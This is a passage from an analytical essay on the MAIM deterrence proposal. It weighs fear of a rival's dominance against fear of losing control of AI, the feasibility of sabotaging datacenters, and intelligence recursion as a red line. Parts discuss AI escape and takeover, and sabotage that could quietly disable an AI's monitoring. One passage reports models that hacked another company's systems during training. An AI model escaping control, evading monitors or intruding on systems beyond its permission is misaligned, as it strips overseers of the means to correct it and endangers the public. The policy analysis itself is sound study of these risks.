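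The proposal could have defended sabotage on safety grounds just as easily. A state may act against a neighbour whose dam is about to burst, even if the neighbour has no hostile intentions. In some respects this would have been a better answer to the charge of aggression, because no one would have to prove what the builder intended. It would also have changed what the threatened state could reasonably demand, from giving up the project to making it safe.

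Critics describe the proposal with the same emphasis. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival "unilaterally develops" superintelligence. This wording allows for fear of an accident, since an escaped system would also threaten survival, but "unilaterally" emphasises who has the technology. Most of the later statements come from Hendrycks or organisations he founded, so they are weak evidence of Schmidt's and Wang's views.

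### Five cases

In a race between two hostile powers, the two fears usually justify the same action, so the difference between them is hard to see. It is clearer when only one of the dangers is present, or when both are present but nobody can act. The table shows what each fear would justify in five such cases.

| Case | Reason to act from fear of dominance | Reason to act from fear of losing control | Likely result |
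|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's well-controlled crash programme | Strong | Weak | Threats of sabotage |
| A reckless project in a weak state | Usually weak | Strong if the project could succeed | Denial of chips, perhaps covert sabotage |
| The state's own project | None | Strong | Depends on domestic supervision and on foreign threats |
| Two rivals advancing in step | Weak while they stay level | Strong on both sides | Both continue unless they agree to stop |
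| An unsafe joint project of the great powers | None among the partners | Strong | Continues unless a partner objects |

The abstract describes a rival's well-controlled crash programme. Even if everybody, including foreign experts, accepted that the builder would keep control, fear of domination would by itself justify sabotage by a hostile power in the model. Good safety work would therefore not protect the builder from attack.

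A bid for dominance might not cross the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja name, which is intelligence recursion. If human scientists directed the research throughout, the programme would not be a recursion, even if it plainly aimed to dominate. Rivals would then have to rely on the general idea of a destabilizing project and judge for themselves when the bid had become serious.

A reckless project in a weak state reverses the situation. A small country might buy a large number of chips and let a careless company train the most capable system it can, without making a serious bid for world power. Some fear of dominance would remain, because the country would no longer be weak if it built a superintelligence and kept it under control. But with carelessness on this scale, an accident is more likely.

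Whether anyone would act depends on how likely the project is to succeed. Suppose it has a 5% chance of reaching superintelligence and, if it does, a 10% chance of staying under control. Because it is poorly defended, sabotage works nine times in ten. With the other values in the model unchanged, a hostile power that sabotages the project averts an expected harm of about 4.4, of which about 4.1 comes from loss of control. That justifies covert interference at a cost of 2 but not an open attack at a cost of 10. Attacking a weak country might cost less than attacking a nuclear power, however, so a great power could still find an open attack worthwhile.

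Hendrycks and colleagues mostly handle such countries outside MAIM. They count small pariah states among the rogue actors whose access to AI chips they want to restrict. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues a looser definition, in which "rogue actors" was shorthand for terrorists and others who are imprudent, not very rational or indifferent to their own survival. Under that definition, a country could qualify through recklessness alone. A small country on good terms with its neighbours, whose government simply fails to regulate a careless company, is neither a pariah nor a rival superpower. Fear of losing control gives other states a reason to intervene there, but the strategy leaves unclear which set of tools they should use. Deterrence would also be one-sided, since the small country could not credibly threaten the other states' AI projects in return.

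Fear of losing control of AI should be most effective when the project is a state's own, because the government can act without risking a war. The government has no reason to fear its own dominance, at least in its dealings with other countries. MAIM affects a state's own project only through the threat of foreign sabotage. That threat gives the government a reason to slow down or supervise its developers, even if it was not worried about control before. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* found the scheme attractive for this reason, arguing that if both sides leave themselves open to sabotage, both have a reason to develop AI carefully, in a planned way and with outside observation.

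Whether a rival restrains a dangerous project depends on what the rival fears. If it fears dominance, it will put heavy pressure on a project that is ahead and ignore one that is behind, however dangerous the trailing project's methods are. The trailing project may well be more reckless, since it can only win by taking risks. Its own government is then the only one likely to restrain it, but that government wants to catch up.

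Domestic supervision needs information that governments may not have. Hendrycks complained to Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that the American government no longer required developers to report what their systems could do, and that China probably knew more about American AI companies than Washington did. He suggested that the government could obtain reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and expected many companies to cooperate anyway. He thought that pressing companies to do more for safety might raise their safety budgets by 1% at best. The reports would be as useful to a government that wanted to know how far ahead it was as to one worried about its own project.

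A rule about dominance works least well when two rivals advance in step, because neither is making a unilateral bid and the balance of power that sabotage is meant to protect is intact. Hendrycks described the situation at the time this way in March 2025, when he told Frazier and colleagues that the United States and China were "roughly tied" in most respects, though he thought the United States had an advantage in chips. If both countries began a recursion in the same month, the balance would survive, but the danger of an accident would be higher than with one project.

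Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger, comparing a race in which both superpowers accept a high risk of losing control to Russian roulette played with the whole world. But sabotage is difficult to use against this danger. Suppose that each project has an independent chance r of ending in a catastrophic loss of control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − r)². If one state stops its rival's project and continues its own, the chance falls to r, a reduction of r(1 − r).

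| Risk in each project (r) | Risk if both continue | Risk if one state stops only its rival | Risk removed by stopping the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 80% | 96% | 80% | 16 points |

When each of two projects has a 10% risk, successfully sabotaging one removes nearly half of the total. When each has an 80% risk, which is closer to the paper's expectation for a recursion at full speed, sabotage removes only a sixth, because the saboteur's own project is still so dangerous. In percentage points, the reduction is largest when each project's risk is 50%, and it shrinks as the risk rises above that. A government that was really afraid of an accident would therefore have to stop its own recursion as well. If it carried on, its sabotage would in effect be an attempt to gain a lead, and a rival would have good reason to see it that way.

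The authors have a reply: if a recursion is as fast as they expect, two projects cannot stay level for long, and each side would fear that the other was about to pull ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line would also apply to both countries, so if each disrupted the other's recursion, both would stop. That would be a good outcome for anyone worried about control, but it would happen because each state feared falling behind. If progress was steady and neither expected to lose its place, both could continue under MAIM toward an accident that neither had any rule for preventing.

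Another reader of the forum post objected to the whole scheme because he thought a race between China and the United States would be won by "just some AI" rather than by either country. He thought a standoff between the two could therefore only be the last stage before AI takeover, and that the only option was to work out how to make a superintelligence that is friendly to people even when nobody controls it. Rejecting the whole scheme goes too far if sabotage can buy time for that work, but he has a fair objection to treating a balance between states as a solution in itself.

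An unsafe joint project would remove fear of dominance, at least among those who take part. If the United States, China and several others built a superintelligence together, shared control over it and promised to divide the benefits, they would meet the condition that Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues. But they could still lose control of it, as a single state could, if they hurried or trusted each other's assurances too readily. The supervised recursion that the paper's conclusion recommends would be safer, but the partners would have to follow that standard voluntarily, because MAIM provides nobody to enforce it.

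States outside the partnership might fear both a rival's dominance and a loss of control over the AI, but if all the great powers belonged to it, those left out would have little capacity for sabotage and much to lose from trying. A frightened partner could act more easily, by withdrawing its chips and staff or refusing to approve the next stage. It would do so only if it feared losing control of the AI, since the partnership would have removed its fear of a rival's dominance. But if the project had grown out of MAIM, its member governments would have learned to watch each other for bids for power, and it might include nobody who was used to watching for an accident.

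### Two readings of the emphasis

There is a good case that loss of control is half of the proposal. The executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* lists it before dominance by one state and treats it as sufficient grounds for sabotage. The paper considers physical attacks on datacenters, the most extreme measure, probably unnecessary, but suggests that leaders might justify them by the danger of letting one actor "risk dominating or destroying the world". It also expects an intelligence recursion, in which AIs develop better AIs, to escape control if run at full speed. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky ways of developing AI, so that rivals choose safer ones, which would be unnecessary if dominance were the only concern.

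Hendrycks's outlook supports this reading. He told Frazier and colleagues that he now put the chance of a catastrophe, or of an outcome extremely bad for everyone, at about 50%, down from 80% some years before. He said most of the reduction in risk would depend on whether the United States, China and Russia stabilised their relations. Someone with these views can see deterrence as a way to prevent an accident, even if the states practising it have other aims.

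That would also explain the public emphasis on dominance. Governments already know how to think about a rival's power, while many doubt that an AI could escape. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* called it a big selling point that countries need only believe superintelligence is possible, not that controlling it is a real problem. An author who feared loss of control most could reasonably emphasize dominance because the audience would accept that premise.

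The case for reading MAIM as a rule about the balance of power begins with its definition, which stayed the same when the paper was revised. It also rests on what happens when either loss of control or dominance is removed as a reason for deterrence. Without the risk of losing control, a hostile power would still have enough reason to threaten a rival's project, and MAIM would survive largely as it is. Without the risk of dominance, two superpowers that both feared an accident would share an interest in preventing it, and they might exchange safety research or agree on inspections before resorting to threats. The need for deterrence rather than cooperation therefore comes mostly from the fear of being dominated.

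Fear of a rival's dominance and fear of uncontrolled AI can have different effects on whether a state shares safety research. In the model, a hostile power expects a harm of 29.4 from a rival's project with a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of staying under control. If it taught the builder methods that raised the chance of control to 90%, the expected harm would fall to 24.6. But the builder might then press ahead with more confidence. If its chance of success rose to 40%, the expected harm would be 32.8, which is worse for the hostile power than not helping. An ally that put the harm of domination at 10 would gain either way, since its expected harm would fall from 27.3 to 5.7, or to 7.6 if the builder became bolder. A hostile power that puts more weight on dominance than on accidents has a reason to let its rival's AI remain unsafe.

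Hendrycks and Khoja's focus on recursion does not settle which reading is right, because they regard recursion as the most plausible path to dominance and also as a plausible path to losing control, and the red line would be in the same place for either reason. The five cases are better evidence, and they favour the balance-of-power reading. The abstract's trigger clearly covers a well-controlled programme that seeks dominance, but it does not cover equally reckless rivals or partners who are reckless together. Uncontrolled AI is about half of the danger they describe, and should be more than half by their own estimate of a fast recursion, but it has a much smaller place in the rule for when states should act. A small change to the definition would correct this. States would have to treat any recursion without adequate human supervision as grounds for intervention, whoever ran it and whether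 or not it gave anyone a lead, and they would have to apply the same rule to their own projects.

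## The means of sabotage and whether the threat would deter

Whichever danger prompts a state to act, MAIM depends on the builder believing that sabotage would ruin its project or lead to something worse for it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are vulnerable enough to make that belief reasonable. Their critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state for long, and some doubt that even a high chance of sabotage would deter it.

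### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that starts with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. Next is covert sabotage, in which agents or hackers interfere with the rival's work and hide their part in it. After that come open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that supply them, and then physical strikes. The last step is broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's list also includes killing leading researchers and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

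In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis writes that starting with mild measures gives the builder a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether such measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step lets a state communicate its growing alarm and its willingness to go further.

Covert sabotage is hard to use as a warning. It is attractive because the attacker can deny it, but a builder that mistakes the damage for a software fault learns nothing about anyone's red lines. If the builder suspects sabotage but cannot tell whether China, Russia or a criminal group was responsible, it doesn't know whose objections to take seriously. A state could privately admit the act to the other government, but it would then lose some of its protection against retaliation.

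### Whether a project can be protected

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leading projects are easy to damage. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

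The extra time is probably a bigger obstacle than the expense. A site that takes 18 months to build above ground would take 4.5 to 7.5 years underground, while competitors kept building in the open. The expense looks less prohibitive than it did in 2025. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites analysts who expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027.

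On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three datacenters of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Datacenters' guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. The Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

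Amazon divides its Emirates region into three separate zones and designs it to survive the loss of one, but the Iranian strikes took out two. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

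Iran's attacks on Gulf datacenters show that a country with no leading AI industry can put large datacenters out of use for six months. But these were ordinary cloud facilities within easy reach of Iran, in small states without nuclear weapons. Iran was also not trying to stop an AI project. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and AP described the disruption as localized and limited. Wildeford and Delaney had predicted that attacks on AI would have the same weakness, because a state could rebuild its datacenters or move training to another site. Moving a training run is harder than moving a bank's website, since the run needs a huge number of specialised chips, and a developer with only one site that large would have nowhere to move it.

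The number of targets therefore matters a lot. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That may well be true of a country's whole AI industry, but a single project uses fewer sites. Suppose an attacker strikes each site once, and each strike has an independent 80% chance of destroying its target. The chance of destroying the whole project is 80% if it has one site, 51% if it has three, and 11% if it has ten. Losing eight of ten sites would still slow the project badly, so the main effect of dispersal is that an attack would probably delay the project rather than end it.

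An intelligence recursion could be easier to disperse than a training run, because many copies of an AI researcher can work in different buildings. Brookings notes that running models and doing research seem to account for a growing share of computing, though some forecasters find the trend unclear. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that algorithms and chips can improve without large datacenters. These improvements will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without a giant site, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow progress but not stop it permanently.

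They also expect covert methods to weaken. A well-funded project might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance would make human sabotage harder. They observe that states with strong cyber forces have so far rarely done severe, well-aimed damage by hacking, even in wartime. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a mistake about what a datacenter was doing could risk nuclear war.

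That is a forecast, and recent work on security only partly supports it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could already use proven technology to build facilities that protect AI models from the most capable states. But these facilities would run finished models, and the report recommends them for national security and emergency services, whereas a recursion would happen in research clusters. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that important defences against state attackers remain underfunded. Cyber defences can also improve much faster than anyone can build underground data centres, so a project may well become secure against hackers while it is still exposed to missiles.

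Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. If a rival does so anyway, refuses talks and continues despite milder sabotage, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

Since March 2026 this evidence has been weaker, because every datacenter operator now has an innocent reason to want protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole AI industry resilient. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it specifically to prevent a preemptive strike.

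These measures are only proposals, and Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence are costly and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Still, if governments followed this advice, the vulnerability that MAIM depends on would shrink even though no one had made a bid for dominance.

### Whether a likely loss would deter

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND made this objection in 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting one's own AI development would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. The threat therefore gives the state little additional reason to stop.

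Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the builder after costs, and a sabotaged one loses the 10 already spent. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the average return from racing is

100(1 − s) − 10s

Suppose a state that races to build superintelligence gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 10 if sabotage stops it, which happens with probability s. Its expected return is 100(1 − s) − 10s. A state that never starts gets zero, so racing is the better choice unless s is above 91%. If the attacker also imposes a penalty of 100, for instance by damaging other parts of the economy, the expected return falls to 100(1 − s) − 110s and the threshold drops to 48%.

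The objection is even stronger for a project already under way. The builder has spent the 10 whether it stops or carries on, so stopping is worth −10 instead of zero, and carrying on is the better choice at any s below 100%. The table gives the chance of success that sabotage needs to deter the builder. The last row is for a case where stopping brings a benefit of 50, such as a rival's promise to stop too.

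| What the builder faces | Before it has started | Once the project is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the project only | 91% | 100% |
| Loss of the project and a penalty of 100 | 48% | 52% |
| Loss of the project, with a benefit of 50 for stopping | 45% | 55% |

In this example, a reward of 50 for stopping deters about as well as a penalty of 100 for going on, and offering the reward is less likely to start a war. Delaney thinks such an exchange is plausible. If China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on itself, and sabotaging them while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke the United States to escalate. MIRI's essay likewise suggests studying how to combine threats with assurances about sharing the benefits.

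Abecassis's own objection, unlike RAND's, is that sabotage would only delay a project, and that delay is too minor a setback to deter a state that could gain world dominance. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. An attack on the hardware would probably not reach all of it. In two tabletop exercises he reports on, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players often have the United States and China covertly sabotage each other. Both sides slow down but continue, and he has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even strikes, halts AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and players' choices are weak evidence of what sabotage would do to a real project.

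Deterrence is harder if sabotage only delays a project. If the sabotaged project still has a chance r of winning later, even sabotage that always works leaves the builder with an expected payoff of 100r − 10, so the builder will race whenever r is above 10%. Sabotage alone deters such a state only if it is nearly certain to work and its effects are nearly permanent.

States may not reason this way. Abecassis points out that governments are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could put leaders off a gamble even if its expected value is positive. But leaders who fear subjugation may accept risks they would normally refuse, and he thinks the uncertainty could strengthen or weaken deterrence.

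Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both objections that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Even if a rival were determined to race whatever the consequences, they argue, repeated interference would slow it, the expense of protection would use up money meant for research, and threats against the most dangerous methods would push it towards safer ones. This is convincing, but it makes delay the main benefit of sabotage. They also claim that in practice no state would keep going against such a response, but they give no evidence for it.

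Abecassis classifies MAIM as deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to call it preemption, but they describe the same mechanism when they say it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This also answers Wildeford and Delaney's objection that nobody could be sure whom to punish, particularly once AI systems can imitate another country's methods.

The reply puts MAIM in the first row of the table, deterrence by denial, where sabotage must be almost certain to succeed. This makes Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about reliability more important. To deter by punishment, the second row, a state has to threaten things beyond the AI project, as the top of the escalation ladder does, and the builder has to know who would carry out the threat. According to the deterrence research that Abecassis draws on, strategists usually consider denial more stable than punishment. He concludes that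 MAIM would probably need punishment, the more dangerous kind, to be strong enough.

The threat of retaliation can also deter a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than face possible nuclear retaliation, especially if it was unsure that its attack would work. Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give the forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that MAIM is the default, about a 25% chance of being right, though they are one analyst's judgements.

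### Stuxnet and the later attacks on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran's experience is a fair test of how long sabotage can delay a project. Around 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. According to MIRI, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an AI project lost 11% of its chips and slowed in proportion, a year's work would take about six weeks longer.

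Centrifuges and chips are not interchangeable, and the delay to Iran was probably longer than that. Obama administration officials reportedly put it at 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that enrichment recovered quickly. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including one inside a mountain at Fordow. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a delay of months, but the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Even with satellites and spies, an attacker may not know for some time how much it has achieved, which makes it hard to decide whether to strike again.

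Iran did not give up enrichment after Stuxnet. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Sabotage therefore delayed the programme but did not deter the government. Still, Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2025, some 15 years after the worm, and repeated attacks may have helped prevent one. Sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited enrichment for a time, also helped, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the delay sabotage caused.

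A year's delay would matter more in AI than it did in Iran. If the United States leads China by about six months, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, a year's setback would put it six months behind. That prospect might persuade the leading country to hold back, or it might persuade the country behind that sabotage was a good way to win. A series of such delays could also hold off superintelligence for the "some years" that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

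Iran could not sabotage its attackers' nuclear programmes in return, whereas the United States and China could each sabotage the other's AI projects. The damage may also be easier to undo in AI. A developer can store copies of a trained model in several places, which is impossible with enriched uranium, and its researchers keep what they have learned if a building burns down, though they would still need chips to continue. The Iranian case shows that a much stronger state can repeatedly slow a weaker one's programme, but no state has yet tried to deter an equal with sabotage.

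### Effects on the control of AI

Delay helps a state that fears domination, because it can use the time to catch up. A state that fears an accident gains only if someone uses the time to make the AI safer. The builder may instead cut safety work to recover its place after losing months to sabotage.

In the earlier model, suppose a project has a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence and, if it does, a 50% chance of keeping it under control. Given the harms assumed in that model, the hostile power expects a harm of 27, while the ally expects 16.5 because it has less to fear from domination. Sabotage lowers the project's chance of success to 25%.

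| What the builder does after the sabotage | Chance of control | Hostile power's expected harm | Ally's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage takes place | 50% | 27 | 16.5 |
| Cuts safety work to catch up | 40% | 23 | 16 |
| Uses the delay for safety work | 60% | 22 | 11.5 |

If covert interference lowers the saboteur's payoff by 2, the hostile power still gains from it whatever the builder does next. The ally gains only if the builder uses the delay well, and otherwise ends up 1.5 worse off. The more a state fears an accident relative to domination, the more the value of sabotage depends on how the builder reacts, which the saboteur does not control.

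Sabotage might also damage safeguards directly. Developers often run an AI's monitoring systems on the same computers as the AI, so an attack meant to make the AI less capable could also disable the monitoring, or change the AI's behaviour in ways that nobody notices. Abecassis expects developers to spot interference because they watch performance closely, but a fault that weakened a model's restraint without affecting its performance would be harder to see. This danger follows from how such projects work, though there is no known case of it.

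Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden code in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then stop trusting its own models with sensitive work. For someone worried about losing control of AI, that would be an improvement if it kept unreliable systems away from weapons.

Threats may also drive projects into secrecy. Mazarr endorses this worry by quoting, with approval, a ChatGPT summary of his strategy, but he offers no evidence for it. The reasoning is sound enough, since a builder that expects an attack has a motive to hide its work, and a hidden project gets less scrutiny from outside scientists who might notice that something is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a standoff in which each side can see the other's work discourages secrecy, and that an unrestrained race would be more opaque. The answer depends on whether the builder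 expects openness to prevent an attack or to help the attacker find its targets.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reach a verdict on whether a standoff would help or hinder alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. States in a standoff would want AI systems that favour their own side and police the other, which could encourage the systems to seek power. But states would train AI to serve their own interests even without a standoff, and a successful standoff would give researchers more time to work on alignment and control.

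Digital and physical security also differ in how they affect control of an AI. RAND recommends strict partitions and one-way data links to protect models from foreign states, and these would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself out. Physical hardening, such as building a datacenter under a mountain, would not keep an AI from escaping, and it would make the datacenter harder for anyone to destroy if the AI stopped obeying people. A government whose main fear is an escape would therefore do best with tight digital security in a building that remained easy to bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be most dangerous under those conditions, because rivals that could no longer interfere quietly could attack only with missiles.

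## Fully automated AI research as the red line

A threat of sabotage can deter a builder only if the builder knows, at least roughly, what would provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues single out intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the work of designing their successors, as the activity worth deterring.

### Two dangers in one activity

Hendrycks and colleagues chose recursion as the red line partly because it could let one state outpace its rivals and hold its lead for years or indefinitely, even if the improvements fell short of an intelligence explosion. They also think that people would struggle to control the process. Control has to begin with the first generation of AI, but the safeguards for today's systems are unreliable. Researchers cannot test later generations at scale without risking disaster, and after losing control they could not go back to a safer configuration. Hendrycks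 and colleagues compare managing a recursion to steering a large institution, which needs constant correction to keep it from drifting away from its mission.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists both dangers among the effects of a rapid acceleration in AI. A small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between firms or states, and there would be less time to put safeguards in place. But that paper attributes both effects to the speed of progress, whereas the red line concerns the absence of people from the research, which may not coincide with rapid progress.

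Anthropic describes one possible future in which people keep control of the direction of research but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder. Anthropic thinks it is already on this path. This would not count as a recursion, but a rival that feared domination would have nearly as much reason to stop it, since the builder's research labour would have grown a hundredfold or more. A rival that feared an accident would have less reason to stop it, as long as the people in charge could follow what their AIs were doing.

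Some loss of control can also happen before research is fully automated. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). People were still setting OpenAI's research priorities. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but a government worried about accidents would want a rule that covered incidents like this one.

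Fear of domination and fear of an accident therefore justify the same response to a full-speed recursion, but each starts before that stage, and at a different point. A state that fears domination would prefer a red line based on how fast its rival is progressing, while one that fears an accident would prefer a line based on how well people supervise the work.

### The time available to respond

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies would give a developer the labour of a million researchers. They conservatively suppose that this labour makes progress only ten times faster. A million researchers is 5,000 times a staff of 200, the round figure Hendrycks has used for OpenAI. A tenfold speed-up therefore means that each tenfold increase in labour less than doubles the rate of progress, so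 the estimate already allows for severe shortages of computing power and other inputs.

Even so, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If a rival took four months to notice the recursion, decide what to do and act, the builder would have made 40 months of ordinary progress. Whether the rival would be too late depends on how far away superintelligence was at the start. If it was N years of ordinary progress away and the recursion multiplied the speed by k, the rival would have N/k years to respond.

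The table compares the tenfold case with a speed-up of 120 times, which would fit a decade into a month.

| Ordinary progress still needed | Time to superintelligence at 10 times the speed | Time at 120 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 9 days |
| 10 years | 12 months | 1 month |
| 30 years | 3 years | 3 months |

If AI did a decade's research in a year, a rival that needed four months to act would be in time only if superintelligence was still well over three years of ordinary progress away. If AI did it in a month, the rival would be too late. Sam Altman's remark about doing a decade's research in a year, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, continues "or a month". But the faster a recursion is, the less useful it is as a red line. Their argument works only if the recursion is fast enough to make a lead of a few months decisive and slow enough for a rival to interrupt.

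The dispute over speed began when Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion "would likely take months" and that rivals could discern and disrupt it. Abecassis answered in an essay for MIRI that others find it plausible that a recursion would go too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this worry as being about "days to weeks", a figure that does not appear in Abecassis's essay, and reply that most projections put the time at months to years.

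Abecassis also argues that, whatever the exact speed of a recursion, a rival that waits until AIs capable of one are at work is reacting as late as it possibly can. The same systems that write software legitimately could soon produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, so the "breakout" distance between acceptable use and decisive advantage is very short. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They write that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to support earlier red lines with more margin.

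*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some support to the longer estimate. It finds that much depends on the generation time, which is how long AI takes to complete one round of improving itself. The most extreme growth, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes three months, five take 15 months. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, five take just under six months, and any number of further generations would also fit within six months. At that rate of shortening, the whole process could finish in two weeks only if the first generation took no more than a week.

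A week is very little time to train and test a new frontier model. But a developer might not need to train one from scratch for each round of improvement. Abecassis points out that further training and better surrounding software can considerably extend a finished model's abilities. Recursive improvement through such upgrades could be faster, though it is unclear how far upgrades alone could take it.

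Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up without additional people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

They put the first factor at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

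The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, and over that period staff came to report that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and cite a survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. A doubling would give only about 4% a point. But they also think the effect has been increasing, so an average over the period may understate its current strength.

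The calculation also shows why full automation need not produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the easiest improvements may run out, and that new algorithms may need more chips, experiments or data before they help. They therefore disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Progress could also speed up mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while abilities that are harder to check lag behind.

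A state enforcing this red line might therefore bomb a fully automated laboratory whose progress was about to stall. It might also ignore a laboratory that had passed the 15% threshold but still employed hundreds of people, because its research was not fully autonomous.

Forecasts are similarly mixed. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and expert forecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which counts gains from better algorithms as well as chips) would triple by 2029, which is still much less than a tenfold speed-up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Both forecasts could be right if AI research is automated without speeding up much. But METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems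 and employs two of the economists, did not conclude that this will happen. It found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and wrote that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR 2026).

So a recursion lasting months looks more likely than one lasting days. But whatever slows it would also make it less decisive, so severe bottlenecks would give rivals time to act while weakening their reason to do so.

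### Measurements of automation in 2026

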